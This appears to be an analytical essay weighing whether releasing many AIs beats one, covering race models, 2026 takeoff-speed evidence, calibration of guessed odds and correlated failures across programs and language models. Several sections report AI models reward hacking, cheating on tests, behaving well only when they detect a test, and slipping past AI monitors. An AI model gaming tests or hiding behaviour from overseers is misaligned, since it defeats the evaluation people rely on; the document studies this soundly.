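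Success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until gain and cost are equal, which happens at

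*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 50% and five teams on 20%. Each added team makes any one team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster with enmity at 0.5:

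| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and the effect is large when cutting corners helps a team win. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Going from two teams to five then reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the winner of five is less likely to be weak. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the danger, which counts against the hope that openness between laboratories will make them safer.

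The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other, that they go straight to the equilibrium, and that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to be slow. Goertzel doubted that complete safety was possible at all. The model also assumes a single winner, so it cannot show whether several AIs would be better than one. Its result counts against having many rival projects on Earth, but not against one careful organisation sending out twenty AIs, because that organisation has nobody to race against.

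Turchin and Denkenberger suggested another reason to expect less care from later projects. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for their country's first bomb while assembling it, though the explosives did not go off. These are only a few incidents, and the first team to build an AI may be first because it was reckless. But if later teams tend to be less careful, the average chance of benevolence falls as the number of projects grows, and formulas with a fixed *p* make dispersal look better than it is.

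Kaj Sotala, who blogs as xuenay (2016), pointed out that even if no project deploys its AI carelessly, having more projects makes it more likely that containment fails in at least one. If each project has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its AI in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 10% with ten projects and 63% with a hundred. Successful containment can also increase the number of AIs, because rivals have time to catch up while the first AI is contained. And if the most effective AI released early can dominate the rest, teams that spend longer on safety may never get to release theirs.

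### How fast takeoff looks in 2026

Takeoff speed helps determine which of these arguments matter most, and the evidence on it improved in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

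The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years' progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also judged that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

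The estimate has clear weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

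A doubling over a year is far slower than the takeoff of hours or days that people on SL4 discussed. It fits a soft takeoff or the early stages of a faster one. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human help, less than a year away. He also noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of a slow takeoff, though the naive extrapolation is weak evidence for a fast one.

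Acceleration also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If progress doubles in speed, a team six months ahead is ahead by what used to be a year's work. Rivals who speed up equally remain six months behind, but they face a more capable opponent during those months. A world with several strong projects could therefore gradually end up with a single winner, even without a sudden takeoff.

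By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for its new model, found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. These results do not rule out a modest acceleration, and a 30% increase would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic.

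In late November, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he considered human oversight essential as the risks grow. The situation may have changed since October, when the company had just released Argon, but an executive's account of a company's success is weaker evidence than a measured trend. The October report also relied partly on opinion, drawing on a survey of twelve senior leaders and specialists.

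## Whether an AI with known, modest odds of benevolence can be built

The calculations for and against dispersal both assume a value for *p*, the chance that an AI turns out benevolent. Five of the six objections in Yudkowsky's January 2004 reply concern whether anyone could build an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being Friendly and know that it had that chance. The sixth, that copies of an inadequate AI would fail together, would apply even if the builder knew the odds exactly.

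### Solving 99% of the problem

Yudkowsky began by doubting that modest odds are easy to achieve. He wrote that a builder must solve 99% of the problem to get a 1% chance of success. He compared the task to building a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine, or writing a document with a 1% chance of being well-formed XML. XML is a text format so strict that one missing bracket makes a document invalid. Someone who doesn't know the rules will practically never write a valid document of any length, while someone who knows them well enough to occasionally succeed needs only a little more care to succeed nearly every time.

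A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose that an AI is Friendly only if its builder gets *k* separate design decisions right, and that each has an independent chance *q* of being right. Then *p* = *q*^*k*, and the builder needs the following success rate on each decision:

| Decisions that must all be right | For a 1% chance of Friendliness | For 20% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 85% | 99.999% |
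| 100 | 95.5% | 98.4% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.99999% |

If success requires 100 correct decisions, a builder who gets each one right half the time has about one chance in 10^30 of succeeding. Yudkowsky is therefore right that even a 1% chance takes great skill when many things have to go right. But the last column supports Goertzel. To raise the odds from 20% to 99.99%, the builder has to cut the error rate on each decision from 1.6% to one in a million. Near-certainty could therefore take far more work than modest odds, even if modest odds could themselves take a great deal.

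Machine learning gives Goertzel's side a better reply than it had in 2004. Developers now train a model on examples and on scores for its outputs, and the result is usually good to a degree. A half-trained model answers some questions well and others badly, rather than failing completely. So developers with only partial skill in training can still produce a model that behaves partly well.

Training may not produce partly good aims. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most of the scores used in training are proxies. User ratings stand in for helpfulness, for example, and passing tests stands in for working code. Models therefore learn "reward hacking", or scoring well in ways their developers did not intend, and Rogero finds that more capable models do it in more sophisticated ways. A model that behaves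 well because good behaviour scores well might act differently when nobody is scoring it.

An AI that is almost right might also be worse than one that is completely wrong. The standard example of the latter is the "paperclipper", which turns everything into paperclips and kills people only because they are in the way. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) listed as an open question how many possible designs close to a Friendly AI are worse than a paperclipper. One such design would be an AI that cared about keeping humans alive but not about whether they wanted to live in the conditions it kept them in. If there are many such designs, a team skilled enough to have a 1% chance of success may risk worse failures than an incompetent team would.

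### Calculating the odds of a badly made program

Yudkowsky's second objection was that even a builder who achieved a 1% chance of Friendliness could not calculate it. To work out the odds from the design, the builder would need to know exactly what counts as Friendly, which variables Friendliness depends on and how much each contributes. A builder who knew all that could build the 99.99% AI instead. His example was NASA, which flew space shuttles successfully many times but badly miscalculated the chance of losing one.

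Nuclear power provides a similar case. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) discusses a $3 million study of reactor safety that assumed a range of likely failure rates at each level of its analysis. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. If they do so at several levels, the errors compound, and even a long and careful calculation can leave people far too confident in its result.

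However, people often estimate odds by counting outcomes, without any theory. A company that has launched twenty rockets and seen four reach orbit can estimate a 20% success rate, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Nobody can do this with fully developed seed AIs, because the result of a trial is known only after the AI has become powerful, and a failed trial could kill the people running it. Builders can only count how often early versions behave well in confinement, and have to assume that later versions will behave similarly.

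Rough odds are good enough for many decisions, but Lichtenstein and colleagues make an exception when the stakes are enormous or when a small error changes which option is best, as when a doctor should give one treatment if the chance of disease is above 40% and another if it is below. Dispersal has enormous stakes and is very sensitive to the estimate. If each of twenty independent AIs has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. That falls to 18% if each AI's true chance is 1%, and to 0.2% if it is 0.01%.

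In his third objection, Yudkowsky goes on to argue that since the builder cannot calculate the odds, the number must come from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that nobody has reason to tell apart. The principle works for a die, whose six faces are interchangeable. Yudkowsky told of an Australian who, asked about his chances in the new national lottery, answered "50/50", since he would either win or not. The man should have applied the principle to the interchangeable tickets rather than to winning and losing. A builder who divides the possibilities into Friendly and unFriendly gets 50% in the same way, and can get 33% by dividing them into Friendly, indifferent and hostile.

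This is a good argument against anyone who reaches 20% by that route, but Goertzel did not. He wrote "20% or 1% (say)" to illustrate odds that might be easier to achieve. When he later argued that the odds were not negligible, he relied on a guess that few starting points lead an AI to seize everything. That guess is weak evidence, but it is about AIs and does not depend on how someone lists the outcomes.

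### How reliable guessed odds are

Yudkowsky's fourth objection was that guessed probabilities "bear essentially no relation to reality". He had in mind research on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a common experiment, people give a range for an unknown quantity, such as a country's population, so that they are 98% sure it contains the true value. If they were well calibrated, the true value would fall outside the range 2% of the time. Yudkowsky wrote that it falls outside 30% to 60% of the time, most often about 45%, and that people do worse on harder questions.

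Lichtenstein and colleagues, who reviewed the early experiments, give a range of 20% to 50%. Some of their results show how much depends on the method:

| What people did | True values outside the 98% range |
|---|---|
| Business students gave upper and lower limits | 46% |
| People gave limits after seeing years of past data | 42% |
| Students gave limits on their first day of practice | 39% |
| The same students gave limits on their fourth day | 12% |
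| Students in another experiment gave limits | 34% |
| Other students in that experiment gave probabilities for stated values | 5% |

Later work confirms that people are bad at setting limits on their estimates. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time contained it about 30% to 35% of the time. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers estimating how long a job would take gave equally wide ranges whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

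The last row of the table matters more for AI. Those students judged stated claims, such as how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people, and they did far better than those who had to supply limits. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that in other studies, too, people were strongly overconfident when they produced ranges but showed little or no overconfidence when they judged someone else's. "How likely is this AI to be Friendly?" also asks for the probability of a stated claim, so the figures Yudkowsky cited probably exaggerate the error to expect.

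Some forecasters are also very well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made about world events over three years. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among people who had training and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. These results refute the claim that guessed odds bear essentially no relation to reality.

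But forecasters in the competition answered hundreds of questions and soon saw whether they were right. An AI builder lacks both advantages, and forecasts are worse without them. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts since 1968 in which experts were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Even when they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The economist Marco Del Negro found that overconfidence grows with the time horizon (Axios, *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024). A builder estimating the odds that a seed AI stays benevolent would be predicting a distant event with no precedent, so the estimate is likely to be much worse than the forecasts in the competition.

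Overconfidence is most damaging in extreme probability estimates. Yudkowsky made this point against people who put the chance of a hard takeoff at a million to one, which implies that they could answer a million equally difficult questions and get at most one wrong. By the same standard, the claim that an AI built by ordinary methods has only a one-in-a-million chance of being benevolent needs a calculation to support it, and a builder's claim of 99.99% needs a proof. Calibration research gives less reason to doubt Goertzel's 20% than to doubt confident pessimism or confident optimism.

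People also need some estimate to act. The writer Michael Anissimov, quoted in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, defended numerical guesses because others can record, check and update them, while people have to convert a phrase like "pretty likely" into a number before they can use it. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance of a hard takeoff this century in double digits and suggested that people who disagreed should spend a day going through the evidence behind their estimates. Guesses used this way are a starting point for argument, but Goertzel's formula needs a more reliable estimate because it treats the guess as a frequency and raises the chance of failure to the twentieth power.

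### The ticket under the hat

Yudkowsky's fifth objection, that plausibility is not frequency, addresses whether an AI with known, modest odds of benevolence can be built. Someone who is 95% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't think that it equals 4 only 95% of the time.

The man who hides his lottery ticket under a hat makes this mistake. He starts by giving himself a 50% chance of winning, but other people seem to find winning very unlikely, so he settles on 20%, which softens the disappointment while leaving some hope. After the draw, he treats each look under the hat as a separate 20% chance, so twenty looks seem to give him a 99% chance of winning. But the 20% described his uncertainty about one ticket, and looking again does not change the ticket's number.

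A builder who says "20%" may likewise mean that about one in five AIs made by this method turns out Friendly, in which case building more helps. Or the builder may be 20% sure that the method works, in which case a thousand AIs still give a 20% chance of success. The estimate can also combine both kinds of uncertainty. If the method is equally likely to succeed 40% of the time or never, the first AI has a 20% chance of being Friendly, and twenty AIs give about a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% if each had an independent 20% chance. The 20% figure alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a second AI is worth making.

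### What a cheating rate measures

Developers and outside testers can now measure how often AI models misbehave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

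The 0.8% figure is the rate at which one model, Astra, cheats, so it does not imply a 99.2% chance that Astra is benevolent. Every copy of Astra presumably cheats at about that rate, rather than eight copies in 1,000 being dishonest and the rest honest. If each chance to cheat is independent, a model with this rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. However, most cheating on a task is far less serious than harming humanity, so a model that sometimes cheats might still be benevolent in the sense that matters here.

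The scores can also vary greatly with the type of test, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out. Gray Swan separately measured how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take over a model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios, warns that a model may correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has a downside. It also notes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use.

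Testers also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses another AI to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because that monitor can overlook cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own figures. The danger could also grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm.

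### When an AI can recognise a test

Better tests would fix some of these faults, but not the problem that Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses. A test can include only a finite number of situations, and an AI may be able to tell that it is in one of them. Let *θ* and *θ*′ be two hypotheses about an AI, for instance that it is benevolent everywhere and that it behaves well only when it detects a test. If both give every possible set of test results *D* the same probability,

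*P*_*θ*(*D*) = *P*_*θ*′(*D*),

then no method that uses only those results can tell them apart. This holds whether the AI is deliberately hiding something or has simply picked up habits that depend on quirks of the test.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test and behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. Ordinary training was enough to produce this behavior. The experiment doesn't show how common such models are, and Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests remain useful for finding violations.

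Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much tests can help. Suppose that 20% of candidate AIs are benevolent and always pass. If half of the bad ones fail, the chance that an AI that passes is benevolent rises to 33%. If 90% of the bad ones fail, it rises to 71%. But if the remaining bad ones can recognise every test of this kind, repeating the tests won't raise the figure. Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers would need information beyond what a model does, such as evidence from its internal workings. This need is more pressing for a seed AI, because the most important thing to learn is how it acts once it can overpower people, and nobody can safely put it in that position to find out.

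### Whether good behaviour lasts

Even a perfect test would only describe the AI as it was before it redesigned itself. Further training can change behaviour a great deal. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But a self-improving AI would go through many changes that nobody had designed to be safe.

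In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel strongly suspected that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would be Friendly enough to want Friendly offspring, but he doubted that this would still be true of the "99'th generation after that". If each generation independently has a 99% chance of passing on its benevolence, that benevolence has a 37% chance of lasting 99 generations. At 98% the figure falls to 14%, and at 95% to 0.6%. A builder would have to know the rate to within about a percentage point to tell good odds from poor ones.

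The risk of losing benevolence may change from one generation to the next, though. A benevolent AI would have a reason to keep its successors benevolent, and it might get better at this as it became more intelligent. If the risk were 10% in the first generation and halved in each one after that, the chance of keeping benevolence through every generation would level off at about 81%. Most of the danger would then come early, when people could still examine the AIs. But if each new design is harder for its predecessor to understand, the risk could grow instead, and the first generation's test scores would be weak evidence about the hundredth.

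## Whether many AIs would fail independently

Yudkowsky's sixth objection was that if someone's best AI isn't good enough, a million copies of it don't give a million independent chances of success, because every copy has the same flaw.

### The ceiling on success

Suppose that a team has one method of building AIs, and that the method has a 25% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each AI has an 80% chance of turning out benevolent, and luck decides which ones do. If it is unsound, none of them do. Each AI then has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of being benevolent, which is Goertzel's higher figure. The chance that at least one of *n* AIs is benevolent is

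0.25 × (1 − 0.2^*n*).

Suppose a method has a chance *c* = 25% of being sound and, if it is, each AI has a chance *r* = 80% of success. The chance that at least one of *n* AIs succeeds is *c*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*), which is 20% for one AI, 24% for two and 25% for twenty or even a million. It can never exceed *c*, because building more AIs only reduces the risk that they all fail by chance when the method is sound. If the AIs were fully independent, each with a 20% chance of success, twenty of them would give a 99% chance of at least one success. After the third or fourth AI that shares a method, a team would gain far more from research that raises *c*.

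Using several methods raises the upper limit on the chance that at least one AI succeeds. The table shows that chance for twenty AIs, if each method independently has a 25% chance of being sound.

| Number of methods | AIs built by each method | Chance of at least one benevolent AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 44% |
| 5 | 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 2 | 94% |
| 20 | 1 | 99% |

Goertzel's arithmetic therefore works if the twenty AIs come from twenty methods that have nothing important in common. Such methods may not exist. If there is a 30% chance that all twenty rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail because of it, the chance that at least one succeeds still cannot exceed 70%. If Goertzel was right to suspect that humane values do not survive radical self-improvement, varying the designs will not help.

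A defender of dispersal can answer that two copies of a seed AI in different surroundings would meet different problems and rewrite themselves differently, so luck might matter more than the original design. If only luck mattered, the formula for independent AIs would apply to copies too. But for dispersal to help, the copies have to diverge in whether they care about people. Twenty AIs that start out indifferent to humans could develop very different interests and all remain indifferent.

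### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in machines with spare parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic pumps but needs only one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wearing out during a flight. If they wear out independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that contaminated fluid ruins every pump, the risk of losing them all is about 10,000 times higher, and adding a fourth pump would hardly reduce it. The contaminated fluid is a common cause, and engineers look for such causes separately because the failure rates of individual parts don't reveal them.

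Design faults are especially likely to be common causes of failure. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare hardware works well because parts wear out independently, and that this reasoning does not extend to software, which does not wear out. If a program is wrong, its copies are wrong in the same way, as Yudkowsky said of AIs.

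In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes. Simpler systems with two programs controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. That safeguard depends on having a safe state to return to, which people would not have after releasing several seed AIs.

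### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million.

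Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics, since the specification was clear on these points. Even the program by the most experienced real-time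 programmer shared several faults with others.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. But the kind of mistake Knight and Leveson found is a serious worry for AI, because builders on different continents who never speak to each other could still share a misunderstanding of what makes an AI benevolent.

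### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. The average of *θ* over all inputs is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)^2, so over all inputs the chance that both fail is

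E[*θ*^2] = E[*θ*]^2 + Var(*θ*),

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much *θ* differs between inputs. Independence would give only the first term. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another. If both conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

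The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and a designer wants a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty they assumed. In another example, most programmers get the same few inputs wrong, and no number of versions can push the failure rate below 5 in a million. Adding versions can even make a system worse, because a larger group is more likely to vote for a mistake that most programmers make. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions for illustration, as nobody had measured the real ones.

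The model also accounts for the ceiling on success. Let *x* be a fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether the team's method is sound, instead of an input. Then *θ* is 20% if the method is sound and 100% if it is not. The chance that all *n* AIs fail is the average of *θ*^*n*. As *n* grows, this average falls towards 75%, the chance that the method is unsound.

Partly shared faults are a greater problem for AIs that are supposed to check one another by voting than for AIs sent to distant stars in the hope that at least one is good. A vote goes wrong if most of the AIs are bad, while the second plan fails only if all of them are. Suppose a shared difficulty gives each builder a 90% chance of failing, and their results are otherwise independent. Out of twenty AIs, a majority will almost certainly be bad, but there is still an 88% chance that at least one is good.

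### What diversity can still do

Later writers defended diversity without claiming that versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits Littlewood and Miller with the argument that different development methods can make a system more dependable, and Hatton with showing that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated. Eckhardt and Lee's example supports this. Five versions made the system about 100 times more reliable than one, although independent failures would have made it more than 100,000 times more reliable.

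Ron and colleagues also repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. Programs written with tools and models from different companies contained this error.

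Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting worked well when one program was wrong on its own but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

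Testing can make the remaining faults more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Knight and Leveson likewise suggested that ordinary testing may catch the unique faults and leave the common ones. If every AI developer used the same safety tests, each AI might become safer but keep the flaws those tests miss.

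A builder also cannot easily prove independence by experiment. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The problem is worse for seed AIs, because measuring how often they fail together would mean letting many of them fail.

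### How alike current AI models are

Researchers can at least measure whether language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Across 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. This does not mean that the models copied each other, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared mistakes have the same effect on a dispersal strategy in either case.

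Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market that closely resembles the calculation for at least one success. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain all of these rejections, but applicants had far fewer than twenty independent chances.

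For tasks that involve averaging answers, a standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation *ρ*, their average is worth as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were making rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number could be worth more than 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2.

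The chance that at least one AI succeeds depends on how often all of them fail together, which cannot be worked out from correlations between pairs. Suppose that each of three AIs fails half the time, and that any two of them fail independently of each other. The chance that all three fail is 12.5% if the three are fully independent, but 25% if the number of failures is always odd and 0% if it is always even.

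Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3% to 8%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 failures may reflect errors in the answer key. If none do, no method of choosing among the models' answers could be right on more than about 95% of the problems.

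Some of Chen's results also support dispersal. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the best of fifteen models was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the fifteen was right 97% of the time. Programs that tried to predict which model to trust captured almost none of this gain. That is a serious problem for a person who needs one answer, but with distant AIs, nobody would have to pick the good one in advance. The 97% is probably too high, though, because it includes lucky guesses. When Chen asked a different set of science questions without listing the options, all the models failed on the same 13% or so.

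### Disagreements in the evidence

How similar AIs are depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of less accurate models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. But on the forecasting questions, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. There may therefore be no single figure for how independent two AIs are.

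How similar models seem also depends on the comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 70 models and found that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71% to 82% similar on average, by a measure of meaning. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that any two answers to one request will be somewhat alike. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded the 80% similarity that the first paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the first paper exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained unexplained. The second paper also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river, but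 without a matched set of human answers, nobody knows how unusual that is.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the same criticism more generally. Apparent excess agreement can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different standard of independence or a different group of models and questions. This casts doubt on precise estimates of how much models have in common. It does less to support using the formula for independent AIs, which ignores shared difficulty.

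Researchers also disagree about whether better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared only models from different developers and also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

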